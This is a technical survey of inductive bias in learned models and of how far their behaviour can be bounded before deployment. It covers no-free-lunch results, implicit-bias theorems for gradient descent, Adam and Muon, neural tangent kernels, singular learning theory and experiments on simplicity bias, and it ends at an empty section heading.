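# Inductive bias of learned models and how far their behaviour can be bounded before deployment

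## What inductive bias is, and what it means to bound a model's behaviour

A machine-learning algorithm takes a finite list of examples, each pairing an input with the right output, and returns a rule that gives an output for every possible input. The examples determine what the rule should do on the inputs in the list, but not on any others. Inductive bias is whatever makes the algorithm prefer one rule over another when both fit the examples equally well. People use trained models almost entirely on inputs that were not in the list, so anyone who wants to know before deployment how a model will behave must either understand that preference or find a way around it. Deployment includes both public release and internal use, as when a company sets a model to work on its own code before any customer has access.

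### Three points and many curves

Suppose the examples pair input 0 with output 0, input 1 with output 1, and input 2 with output 2. The straight line y = x passes through all three points. So does every curve of the form y = x + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2), for any number c, because the added term is zero at 0, 1 and 2. At input 3, the line gives 3, the curve with c = 1 gives 9, and the curve with c = −1 gives −3. Most people would answer 3 because they prefer straight lines, since the other two curves fit the examples equally well.

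The computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than consistency with the examples. Gordon and desJardins (1995) start from this definition in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* and describe a learner that has to find out which toy blocks stay put on a table. Its two examples are a small blue cube that is stable and a small red sphere that rolls off. A learner that favours colour concludes that blue blocks are stable, while one that favours shape concludes that cubes are. Both conclusions fit the examples, but they disagree about a small blue sphere.

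### Networks, weights and training

Each candidate rule is a hypothesis, and the set of rules an algorithm could return is its hypothesis space. A loss function measures how badly a hypothesis does on the examples, for instance by adding up the squared differences between its outputs and the correct ones. Training is the search for a hypothesis with a low loss.

In deep learning, the hypotheses are neural networks. A network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. Engineers also call the constant a "bias", but it is unrelated to inductive bias. The most common nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The toy network in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026)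 has 42 weights and 10 constants, so each setting of these 52 numbers is one hypothesis. Large modern networks have billions.

Gradient descent finds the setting of the weights. At each step the computer works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A network that matches its examples very closely may do worse on new inputs than one that matches them loosely, which is called overfitting. The curve with c = 1 would be overfitting if the true relation were the straight line.

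The choice among fitting curves is much harder to see in a network than with three points and a ruler. *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (2021) considers a network with one input, one output and a single layer of ReLU neurons. When the layer has more neurons than there are data points, infinitely many weight settings fit every point exactly. Unless we know how training arrived at the weights, we can say little about the function between two neighbouring points. A network's inductive bias therefore comes from the whole training recipe, including the architecture, the starting weights, the optimizer and any penalty in the loss, and usually nobody has written that bias down.

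### Hard and soft bias

A hard bias rules out some functions entirely, while a soft bias only ranks them. Convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, are the usual example of hard bias. In a plain network, each neuron has its own weight for every pixel. In a convolutional layer, each neuron receives only a small patch of pixels, and all the neurons share one set of weights, so a pattern produces the same response wherever it appears in the image. The layer therefore cannot compute functions that treat the top left corner differently from the bottom right.

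*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) illustrates soft bias with a high-order polynomial, f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + …, whose loss includes a penalty equal to the sum of γʲwⱼ² over all the terms. Because γ is greater than 1, higher powers are penalised more. Take γ = 10 and the three points again. The straight line has w₁ = 1 and a penalty of 10. The curve with c = 1 is 3x − 3x² + x³ and has a penalty of 90 + 900 + 1,000 = 1,990. Both fit perfectly, and training will produce something very close to the line, rather than the exact line Wilson describes. Among the cubics through these points, the one with the smallest penalty has c near −0.01 and gives 2.94 at input 3 rather than 3. If further points lay well off the line, the loss from missing them would outweigh the penalty and the curve would bend to meet them, which a model restricted to straight lines could not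 do.

Wilson argues that soft biases are generally better than hard ones. In his simulations, a penalized polynomial of order 15 matched or beat both an unpenalized one and a plain quadratic on three problems of differing complexity, at every training set size. These are one-dimensional toy problems, but he also cites work on networks with a soft preference for symmetry. They often matched networks with the symmetry built in when the data had it exactly, and did much better when the data had it only approximately or not at all.

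Even a hard bias may hold only approximately in the program that runs, so a guarantee based on the network's design may fail. Wilson reports a finding that trained vision transformers, which have no built-in rule about shifted images, can respond more consistently to shifts than convolutional networks do. Convolutional networks lose some of their exact symmetry to aliasing, the distortion that arises when a network samples an image too coarsely.

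### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems show, in a sense that needs care, that no algorithm has a bias that is right for every problem. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a version small enough to check by hand. Each morning for three days, someone predicts whether breakfast will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier days went. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible prediction algorithms. Whatever an algorithm predicts on a given day, one outcome makes it right and the other makes it wrong, so each pattern of hits and misses corresponds to exactly one history. Each algorithm is therefore never wrong in one history, wrong once in three, wrong twice in three, and wrong every day in one. If all 8 histories are equally probable, every algorithm has an expected error of one half.

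The general theorem rests on the same idea. If there are two labels and all ways of labelling the inputs are equally probable, every learning algorithm has an expected error of one half on inputs outside its training set. Cross-validation is the standard practice of choosing the algorithm that does best on held-out data, while "anti-cross-validation" chooses the one that does worst. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, concluded that, loosely speaking, anti-cross-validation does better than cross-validation on as many targets as it does worse.

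How much this matters depends on the premise of equal probability. Sterkenburg and Grünwald endorse an objection that Rao and colleagues raised in 1995: if every labelling of the unseen inputs is equally probable, past examples carry no information about new ones, so the theorem's premise already rules out learning. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, replies that he uses the uniform distribution as a mathematical tool and does not claim that the world follows it. In his account, an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the distribution of problems it meets. The fact that real problems are not uniformly distributed does not by itself favour any particular algorithm, because some non-uniform distributions would favour its rivals.

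Real data are not drawn from a uniform distribution, and a learner that favours short descriptions has structure it can exploit. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure the simplicity of a string of data by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Under a uniform distribution, fewer than two strings in a million can be shortened by 20 bits or more, so almost none are simple. Yet Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real image collections and of many real tables of data to far below their uncompressed length.

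A preference for simplicity still requires an assumption. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that description length is relative to a chosen language, and that the lengths of a given sequence in two languages can differ by any amount. The part of the no-free-lunch results that still holds is weaker than Wolpert's equivalence and harder to dispute. For any algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. Every claim about unseen inputs therefore rests on some assumption about where those inputs come from.

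### The four parts of a bound

A bound on a model's behaviour is a statement that the behaviour stays within a specified limit. It has four parts: the property it limits, the set or distribution of inputs it covers, its strength (on average, with high probability, or for every input) and the assumptions it depends on. For example, the makers of a classifier that sorts photographs of road signs might want to establish three things.

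| Statement | Property | Inputs | Strength | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error below 2% | Wrong label | New photographs from the source of the test set | Average over photographs, at 95% confidence | Independent test photographs, none of which influenced training |
| No change of label near one photograph | Same label throughout | All images within a given distance of that photograph | Every input | The running program computes what the proof analysed |
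| Fewer than one failure in a million uses | A failure, defined in advance | Uses after deployment | Average rate, at a stated confidence | Tested uses resemble real ones |

The first statement can be established with a standard inequality. If a model is fixed before the test, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true error is at most its test error plus √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of test photographs. With 10,000 photographs and δ = 0.05, the added term is about 1.2 percentage points. A model that makes 70 mistakes has a test error of 0.7%, so the bound on its true error is below 2%.

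The 95% describes how reliable the procedure is. If many teams each drew a fresh test set and did this calculation, at least 95% of them would reach a true statement. Wolpert objects to guarantees of this type because they hold the true function fixed and average over possible data sets, whereas the user knows the data set but not the function. Turning the 95% into a probability about this particular classifier requires a prior assumption about which functions are likely.

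None of the three statements implies the others. A classifier with 1% error may still change its answer when someone alters a few pixels of a correctly labelled photograph. Formal verification can prove that the label stays constant around one photograph, but that label may be wrong throughout, and the proof covers no other photograph. Passing 10,000 tests is weak evidence for the third statement, because a classifier that failed once in 100,000 uses, ten times the permitted rate, would still pass all 10,000 about nine times in ten.

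Deployment makes the most difference to the input column. Engineers who try out a model inside a company send it different inputs than outside users do after release, so a failure rate measured on one group's inputs applies to the other's only with a further assumption.

### Why knowing the bias and having a bound are different things

"Training favours simple functions" may be a true description of an algorithm, but it is not a bound, because it doesn't specify a property or a set of inputs. It also leaves open whether the simple function is the right one. In the blocks example, someone who knew for certain that the learner favours colour over shape could predict its answer for the blue sphere, but would need to know something about blocks to tell whether that answer was correct.

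A precise description of a learner's bias gives a bound on its error when combined with an assumption about the world. Suppose a learner always connects neighbouring data points with straight segments, and the true function never rises or falls faster than L units of output per unit of input. Between two points a distance h apart, the learner's error then cannot exceed Lh/2. With L = 2 and points one unit apart, the error is at most 1 at every input between them. Without the assumption about steepness there is no such bound, even though the description of the learner is just as precise.

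A bound on a model's behaviour may not require any account of its inductive bias. The road-sign calculation used the number of mistakes and the number of photographs, so it would give the same result for a neural network, a lookup table or a panel of human judges. A proof that the label stays constant for all images near one photograph uses the finished weights, regardless of how they were produced. Even a theorem that includes a ranking of hypotheses may not need the training process's true ranking. Wilson presents a bound in which the analyst assigns each hypothesis a prior weight before seeing the data. The bound stays valid if the training process followed a quite different preference, although a poor match makes it looser.

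The 2% figure applies only to photographs from the same source as the test set. If people use the classifier in a country with different road signs, the figure no longer applies. Many functions fit the old photographs, and the network's behaviour on the new signs depends on which of them training selected.

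## Theorems about which functions training favours

For a few kinds of model, mathematicians have proved which function training selects from the many that fit the training data. A typical theorem shows that training ends at the function that is smallest by a specific measure of size, even though the loss does not include that measure. Researchers call this part of inductive bias "implicit bias". The proofs are exact, but each covers a narrow class of networks, and most hold only in a limit such as infinite training time or infinite width.

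### Least squares from a zero start

If a model with two weights outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example pairs the input (1, 2) with the output 5, the model fits the example whenever w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. Because there are fewer examples than weights, the problem is underdetermined, meaning that infinitely many settings of the weights fit, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2).

If the loss is ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)², its gradient is (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) times the training input (1, 2), so every step of gradient descent moves the weights along the direction (1, 2). Starting from (0, 0) with a learning rate (the factor that scales each step) of 0.1, the first three steps reach (0.5, 1), (0.75, 1.5) and (0.875, 1.75). Each step halves the remaining distance to (1, 2), which is the shortest of all the weight vectors that fit. Its squared length is 5, compared with 10 for (3, 1) and 25 for (5, 0), which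 also fit.

The same argument works for any number of examples. The gradient of the squared error is always a weighted sum of the training inputs, so weights that start at zero remain such a sum, as does their limit w. Any other weights that fit the data have the form w + u, where u changes none of the outputs on the training inputs. So u is perpendicular to every training input, and therefore to w. By Pythagoras, the squared length of w + u is the squared length of w plus that of u, so w is the shortest set of weights that fits the data, known as the minimum-norm solution.

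The proof assumes a linear model, squared error, a starting point of zero and steps small enough for training to converge. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) explains that training from any other starting point ends at the nearest solution that fits the data. For example, training that starts at (3, 0) ends at (3.4, 0.8).

This determines the model's output on new inputs. For the input (1, 0), the minimum-norm solution gives 1, while the weights (3, 1) give 3 and (5, 0) give 5. But which solution is shortest depends on the units of each feature, so preferring the shortest is a simplicity bias only relative to a choice of coordinates. If the second feature is in units ten times larger, the training input becomes (1, 0.2), gradient descent ends near (4.81, 0.96), and the output for (1, 0) is 4.81.

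The setting that training reaches also depends on the optimizer. Adam and its variants are the usual optimizers for language models. Adam divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of that weight's recent gradients. In the example, the second weight's gradient is always twice the first's, so the division cancels the factor of two and both weights move by equal amounts. If Adam starts at zero and settles, it therefore settles at (5/3, 5/3), the fitting setting whose largest weight is smallest.

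### Classification and the maximum margin

A linear classifier with labels +1 and −1 predicts the sign of its output. Training data are separable if some setting of the weights classifies every example correctly. The standard loss is the logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the output multiplied by the correct label. This loss is positive for every finite m, so on separable data, once the classifier gets every training example right, gradient descent keeps lowering the loss by making the weight vector longer, without end. The vector's length doesn't affect the sign of the output, so the predictions depend only on its direction.

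Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that when a linear classifier is trained by gradient descent with logistic loss on separable data, the direction of its weights converges to that of the maximum-margin separator, whose boundary stays as far as possible from the nearest training example. This is also the direction of the shortest weight vector for which the label (+1 or −1) times the classifier's output is at least 1 on every example.

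This happens because an example with large m contributes to the gradient with a strength of about e⁻ᵐ. If two examples have m = 10 and m = 20, the first counts about 22,000 times as much as the second, and the ratio increases as the weights grow. In the end only the examples nearest the boundary, called support vectors, affect the direction. The weights approach a sum of those inputs with non-negative coefficients, the condition that identifies the maximum-margin separator.

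The theorem requires separable data, a linear model, a small enough fixed step size and a loss with an exponential tail. Unlike the least-squares result, it holds from any starting point. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Savarese and colleagues (2018) extended the theorem to linear networks of any depth and showed that it fails for losses with much heavier tails.

The direction converges very slowly. After t steps, its distance from the limit is of order 1/log t, while the loss is of order 1/t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss by a factor of about a thousand but only halves the distance. For linear models with exponential loss, Nacson and colleagues improved the rate to (log t)/√t by enlarging the steps as the gradients shrink.

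Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Between 50 and 4,000 passes through the data, the error on held-out photographs fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, although the loss on the same photographs rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The theory accounts for both changes: as the weight vector grows, each remaining mistake adds more to the loss, while the boundary may still be improving. But the theorem does not cover this network, and nearly all the improvement came before the training error reached zero. Between 2,000 and 4,000 passes, the held-out error fell only from 8.92% to 8.9%.

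### Deeper networks

Adding layers can change the preference without changing the set of available functions. If each weight wⱼ in the linear model is replaced by a product aⱼbⱼ, the model can still compute the same linear functions. The smallest value of a² + b² for which ab = w is 2|w|, so a preference for short vectors of a's and b's is a preference for a small sum of absolute values of the w's, which tends to set many of them to zero. Vardi describes the general result for these "diagonal" linear networks, where greater depth strengthens the preference for few non-zero weights. But in fully connected linear networks, the limit is the ordinary maximum-margin separator at any depth.

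A single positive example, the input (1, 2), shows how much this matters. Adam starts from zero here, and the diagonal network starts from small positive weights.

| Training recipe | Measure it minimises, with m at least 1 | Limiting direction | Label for (3, −2) | Label for (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on w | Length | (1, 2) | −1 | +1 |
| Adam on w | Largest absolute weight | (1, 1) | +1 | +1 |
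| Gradient descent on a and b | Sum of absolute weights | (0, 1) | −1 | −1 |

All three recipes fit the example, and no two of them agree on both new inputs.

For nonlinear networks, the strongest results concern homogeneous ones, in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. Plain ReLU networks are homogeneous if they have no skip connections (links that carry a layer's input past it) and no added constants beyond the first layer. Vardi reports that if gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps brings such a network to a low enough loss, the direction of the weights converges to a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point of the margin problem. KKT points are the counterpart, in problems with constraints, of points where the slope is zero. Every best solution of the margin problem is a KKT point, but a KKT point may not be even locally best, just as y =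 x³ is flat at zero without having a minimum there.

The margin here also concerns the weights rather than the function they compute. The theorem doesn't establish whether a short weight vector corresponds to a function that people would call simple.

When Vardi wrote, these results did not cover networks with skip connections, which include most modern designs. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) proves convergence to a KKT point for nearly homogeneous networks, including some with skip connections, if the data satisfy a strong form of separability.

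### Adam, Muon and transformers

Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the margin results to the optimizers that companies use for large models. Adam favours the margin that measures the size of the weight vector by its largest entry, as in the table. Muon, a newer optimizer that treats each layer's weights as a matrix, favours a margin based on the spectral norm, which is the most that a matrix can stretch an input. Both results assume that the direction of the weights converges, and they cover only smooth homogeneous networks, which excludes those that use the ordinary ReLU.

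They also need the learning rate to fall faster than t^(1/D − 1), where D is the depth. For ten layers, the rate must fall by a factor of roughly 250,000 over the first million steps. Engineers commonly keep it constant or lower it far more slowly. In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) found that the preference proved for Adam disappears under those schedules. With a constant rate and more than two layers, no convex measure of the weights, such as a squared norm, describes where Adam ends up on deep linear networks, apart from trivial measures that express no preference. For networks with one neuron per layer, they ruled out non-convex measures as well. On one fixed pair of examples, changing only the starting weights can lead Adam to a continuous range of final directions.

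The cause is Adam's running average of squared gradients. Under these schedules, the squared gradients shrink about as fast as the average discounts old ones, so early gradients continue to make up a significant share of the average. The relative step sizes of the weights therefore settle at values that depend on the whole course of training. Gronich and Vardi still proved that the limit satisfies the KKT conditions for a weighted margin, but the weighting also depends on the course of training, so nobody can determine it from the data and the architecture alone.

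This negative result applies to an idealised Adam that runs in continuous time, uses all the examples at every step and omits the small constant that engineers add to prevent division by zero. Even so, it removes the hope, raised by the earlier theorems, that each optimizer has one fixed measure of simplicity.

Transformers, the architecture behind language models, are harder to analyse because their attention layers compute a score for each earlier token (a word or piece of a word), turn the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and take a weighted average. Theorists have made progress by simplifying the model until a margin problem reappears. *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (2025) studies a transformer whose output is linear in its one trained matrix, so the theorem of Soudry and colleagues applies unchanged. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026)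 gives a maximum-margin theorem for a minimal attention model that must find a matching item and copy what belongs to it. Although the loss is squared error, the attention parameters still grow without limit, and in the limit all the attention falls on the true match.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a one-layer model in *Theoretical Analysis of Muon on Transformers for Next-Token Prediction*. They use Muon to train the part that maps each token to a prediction, then freeze that part and train the attention scores. The scores approach the largest possible spectral margin between the correct token and the others, with a remaining gap of order (log t)/√t. The paper also shows that if token u outranks token v in a training context that ends in a given token, u outranks v in every new context that ends in the same token, and that such orderings combine into chains.

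These conclusions depend on three assumptions about the data, none of which holds for real text. The assumptions are that every token has exactly one correct successor, that every context contains the token that determines the answer, and that this token occurs at least as often as any other.

Part of this pattern may arise without a margin. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) shows that training the attention scores together with the values they average pushes attention towards a few items, even when a more even spread would represent the same predictor.

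### Very wide networks learn smooth components first

The results so far describe where training ends, but a theorem in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) describes the whole course of training for infinitely wide networks.

Jacot and colleagues' analysis centres on the neural tangent kernel, a function K(x, x′) that measures how much a training step on input x′ changes the output at input x. For each weight, the derivative of the output at x is multiplied by the derivative at x′, and K is the sum of these products over all the weights. In an ordinary network, the kernel depends on the random starting weights and changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, it approaches a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the scale of the starting weights, and that it stays constant throughout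 training. With so many weights, the output can change a great deal while each neuron's activity hardly changes.

When the kernel is fixed and the loss is squared error, the errors on the training examples follow a linear differential equation. They split into patterns, called eigenvectors, that each shrink without changing shape. After time t, the error along eigenvector i is its initial size multiplied by exp(−λᵢt), where λᵢ is the corresponding eigenvalue.

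Suppose two training inputs are close together, with K = 1.01 between each input and itself and K = 0.99 between the two. The errors on them can be split into two patterns. In one, the errors are equal, and λ = 1 after dividing by the number of examples, as the theorem does. In the other, they are equal and opposite, and λ = 0.01. By t = 5, the first pattern has shrunk to e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, of its initial size, but the second has shrunk only to e⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or 95%. If the correct outputs are 3 and 1 and the network starts at 0 on both, its outputs at t = 5 are about 2.04 and 1.94. It has learned the average of the correct outputs but almost nothing about the difference between them. Its outputs don't reach 2.99 and 1.01 until t = 500.

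The network first learns smooth components, which treat neighbouring inputs alike, and learns rapidly varying ones last. This spectral bias is one reason to stop training early, because noise in the data is often in the components learned slowly. On 512 handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues found leading eigenvalues of 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first belongs to a nearly constant function, which such a network would learn about 42 times faster than the next component.

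The proof covers fully connected networks with a smooth nonlinearity, trained by infinitesimally small steps. The ReLU isn't smooth at zero, but Jacot and colleagues did not think smoothness essential and used ReLU networks in their experiments. The kernel stayed almost fixed over 200 steps in networks with 10,000 neurons per hidden layer, but grew visibly in networks with 500.

The main thing the kernel limit leaves out is feature learning. In a trained image network, the hidden layers come to respond to features that matter for the task, such as edges or textures. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) explains that in the kernel limit, the weights stay close to their random starting values, and the network behaves like a fixed set of features with adjustable coefficients. It is then equivalent to a kernel method, a classical non-parametric model.

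The omission comes from how the limit is taken, not from width itself. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) describes an alternative called μP, a rule for scaling the starting weights and the learning rate with width, designed to keep features changing even at infinite width. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (2025) uses a related scaling to describe how features develop in networks with skip connections as depth also goes to infinity. With these scalings the equations are no longer linear, so there is no fixed list of eigenvalues to show what the network will learn first.

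The kernel result and the margin results can both apply to the same network. Vardi describes an analysis of diagonal linear networks in which training stops at a fixed small loss, such as 10⁻¹⁰. If the starting weights are large relative to that target, the network behaves as in the kernel limit and favours short weight vectors. The preference for few non-zero weights appears when training continues indefinitely. Which theorem describes a real training run therefore depends on the scale of the starting weights and when training stops.

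### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe developed a Bayesian approach that ignores the path of training and measures how many weight settings fit the data well. Each setting starts with a prior probability. After n examples, that probability is multiplied by e^(−nL), where L is the setting's average loss, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. The free energy of a region of settings is minus the logarithm of its total before rescaling, so regions with low free energy end up with most of the probability.

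Watanabe showed that for large n the free energy is about nL + λ log n, where L is the lowest average loss in the region and λ is the learning coefficient, unrelated to the eigenvalues above. The learning coefficient measures how quickly the volume of nearly optimal settings shrinks as data accumulate. If the share of settings within about 1/n of the lowest loss falls as n^(−λ), its negative logarithm is λ log n.

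In a regular model, such as linear regression with independent inputs, the data determine every parameter. Each parameter's range of acceptable values narrows as 1/√n, so with d parameters the volume shrinks as n^(−d/2), and λ = d/2. Neural networks are singular, meaning many different weight settings can compute the same function, so λ can be much smaller than d/2.

The simplest case is a model with output abx, which depends only on the product of its two weights. If the true output is always zero, the excess loss is proportional to (ab)². With n = 10,000 examples, the settings that fit to within 1/n are those with |ab| below 0.01. They fill an area of 0.01 × (1 + ln 100), or about 0.056, of the square where a and b are between 0 and 1. In a regular model with excess loss a² + b², the corresponding area is about 0.00008, which is about 700 times smaller. As n grows, the first area shrinks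 as 1/√n, apart from a logarithmic factor, so λ is ½, while the second shrinks as 1/n, so λ is 1, half the parameter count. For a product of a hundred weights, λ would still be ½, compared with 50 for a regular model of the same size.

The formula describes a soft bias towards simple regions that enough data can override. Compare a simple region with average loss 0.51 and λ = 5 to a complex one with average loss 0.50 and λ = 50. With 10,000 examples, the complex region's better fit counts 100 in its favour, but its larger λ counts about 414 against it, so nearly all the probability is in the simple region. With 100,000 examples, the figures are 1,000 and about 518, so the preference reverses. The switch happens at around 49,000 examples.

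Watanabe's theorem covers a wide class of models, including networks with smooth nonlinearities of any depth and finite width, and it doesn't require the features to stay fixed. But it describes the Bayesian distribution over weights, while gradient descent follows one path to one setting of the weights. Random weights are more likely to land in a region with a large volume, but the theorem doesn't establish that the same is true of training. Experiments can check how far it is. Exact values of λ are also known only for a few families of models, such as linear networks.

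### From a theorem to a trained network

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, tested how much the starting weights matter. They trained a nine-layer network with skip connections on CIFAR-10 and varied only the scale of the random starting weights. With a low learning rate and stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small batch of examples, every version reached at least 99.5% accuracy on the training data. Accuracy on test photographs ranged from 85.0% at the smallest starting scale to 58.6% at the largest, and extending training to 5,000 passes through the data left this gap almost unchanged. A theorem about the limit of infinite training, where the starting point no longer matters, would not have predicted the 26-point difference.

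Das and colleagues found that under Adam, test accuracy in a finite run varied by only 4.3 points as the overall scale of the starting weights changed. This is compatible with Gronich and Vardi's proof that Adam's limit depends on the starting weights, because the proof concerns the final direction of the weights in deep linear networks. Stochastic gradient descent also lost its dependence on the starting scale under a well-tuned recipe with a higher learning rate and a penalty on large weights. No existing theorem covers a whole training recipe of the kind used for large models.

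For the two-weight model at the start of this section, the theorem and the data determine the entire function, so anyone can compute its output for any input. For a deep ReLU network, the corresponding theorem only narrows the limit to a set of KKT points, and a real training run stops before the limit. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about closing much of this gap, but the theory they expect would mainly predict coarse statistics of training and would prioritise accurate average-case predictions over worst-case guarantees. Such a theory could predict a model's average loss on new text without determining its answer to any single request.

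## Experiments on which functions networks learn

Researchers can study a network that no theorem covers by setting its weights at random, or training many copies of it, and recording which functions result. Most of these experiments use small networks and artificial data, because researchers can count the possible functions or control which cues the data contain only in such settings.

### Random weights on seven binary inputs

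The parameter-function map pairs each setting of a network's weights with the function the network then computes. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) measured how unevenly this map covers the possible functions. Their network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one binary output, with about 2,000 weights and constants. Without training the network, they drew these numbers at random up to ten billion times and recorded which function it computed each time.

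Seven binary inputs form 128 patterns, so a function can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones, listing its output for each pattern in a fixed order. There are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) such strings, and the network can produce almost all of them. In ten billion draws, the frequencies of the functions closely followed Zipf's law, under which the function of rank r has probability 1/(88.7r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸. The most common function would then turn up in about 1.1% of draws, and the thousand most common together in about 8%. If all functions were equally probable, the chance of drawing any function twice in ten billion draws would be less than one in 10¹⁸. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but only about ten of these can be observed directly in ten billion draws, and the rest are extrapolated from the fitted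 curve.

They measured complexity with a method based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which reads a string from left to right and stores each new pattern in a dictionary. A regular string such as 010101… needs fewer entries than an irregular one. All the high-probability functions had low complexity. A theorem from algorithmic information theory predicts this. If the map itself has a short description, a function of complexity K has a probability of at most about 2^(−aK + b), where a and b depend on the map. The theorem gives the form of the bias if a map has one, but not whether it has one, so they needed the sampling to show that this network is biased.

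Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, varied the strength of untrained networks' bias toward simple functions to test whether it is connected to how well networks generalize after training. They used ten-layer networks with the tanh nonlinearity, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. Increasing σ_w, the spread of the random starting weights, weakens the bias in tanh networks but has almost no effect on it in ReLU networks.

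They trained each network on 64 of the 128 patterns until it made no mistakes, then tested it on the other 64. About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than guessing. Networks with σ_w = 1 made far fewer errors than those with σ_w = 8 when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. Over 1,000 random starts per target, the networks with σ_w = 1 most often found a function simpler than the target, while those with σ_w = 8 typically found more complex ones.

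Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weaker bias, at σ_w = 8, makes the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. A randomly drawn function is still likely to be complex, because the number of functions of complexity K grows as 2ᴷ. If each function's probability fell as 2^(−K/2), a function of complexity 20 would be about a trillion times as probable as one of complexity 100. But there are 2⁸⁰ times as many functions at complexity 100, so a draw would still be about a trillion times as likely to have complexity 100 as complexity 20. If the probability fell as 2^(−K), a draw would be equally likely to have any level of complexity, which is close to what Mingard and colleagues measured at σ_w = 1.

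They also imposed a hard limit by discarding every trained network whose function exceeded a chosen complexity. Raising the limit above the target's complexity barely changed the errors of the networks with σ_w = 1 but steadily increased the random learner's errors. For these simple Boolean targets, a strong soft bias made the hard limit unnecessary.

### Which components produce the bias

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) drew random weights for many architectures and plotted each network's output over a grid of two-dimensional inputs as a greyscale picture. ReLU networks gave smooth pictures at every depth from one to six layers, even with weights ten times the usual starting size. With tanh, Gaussian or sine nonlinearities, the pictures became much more intricate as the depth or the weights increased.

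The difference comes from how each nonlinearity responds to scaling. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), so multiplying all of a layer's weights and constants by c multiplies the layer's output by c without changing the output's shape. For z between −1 and 1, tanh(cz) is nearly a straight line when c is small and nearly a step when c is large.

Skip connections pushed networks towards low-complexity functions, whichever nonlinearity they used. Layer normalization, which rescales a layer's activity to zero mean and unit variance, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention layers do, raised complexity, while width had no effect. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. With random weights, its functions looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but they found it practically useless.

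The preference also appeared after training. In one task, each input was a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depended on the remainder when their sum was divided by M. As the sum grows, the label switches back and forth, more often when M is small. A ReLU network generalized for M = 10, but for M = 7 and M = 4 it failed on new inputs even when it fitted the training data perfectly. Some networks with other nonlinearities learned all three versions once the researchers tuned a constant multiplier in front of the nonlinearity. Others failed at every setting, so matching the target's complexity was not enough.

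In a follow-up, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for real tasks on which the ReLU's bias does harm. They replaced the ReLU with a piecewise linear curve of about 50 adjustable points and chose the curve that made newly initialized networks do best on held-out examples. This brought little improvement on four standard image classification datasets. A curve that started as a ReLU ended up close to the GELU, a smooth variant already in wide use.

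The gains were larger when the same networks had to output a digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten classes. They were also larger on many of 16 real data tables. ReLU networks generally did worse on these tables than boosted decision trees, which combine many small sets of yes-or-no rules, but networks with learned curves matched the trees. In a table, a small change in the input, such as from Sunday to Monday, can abruptly alter the right answer, which seldom happens with images. On addition modulo 27, networks with a learned curve converged about ten times faster.

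These results fit the idea that ReLU networks are too biased towards simplicity for some tasks, but complexity does not explain all of the gains. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, networks with ReLUs and networks with learned curves reached different accuracies at the same measured complexity.

### Data with competing cues

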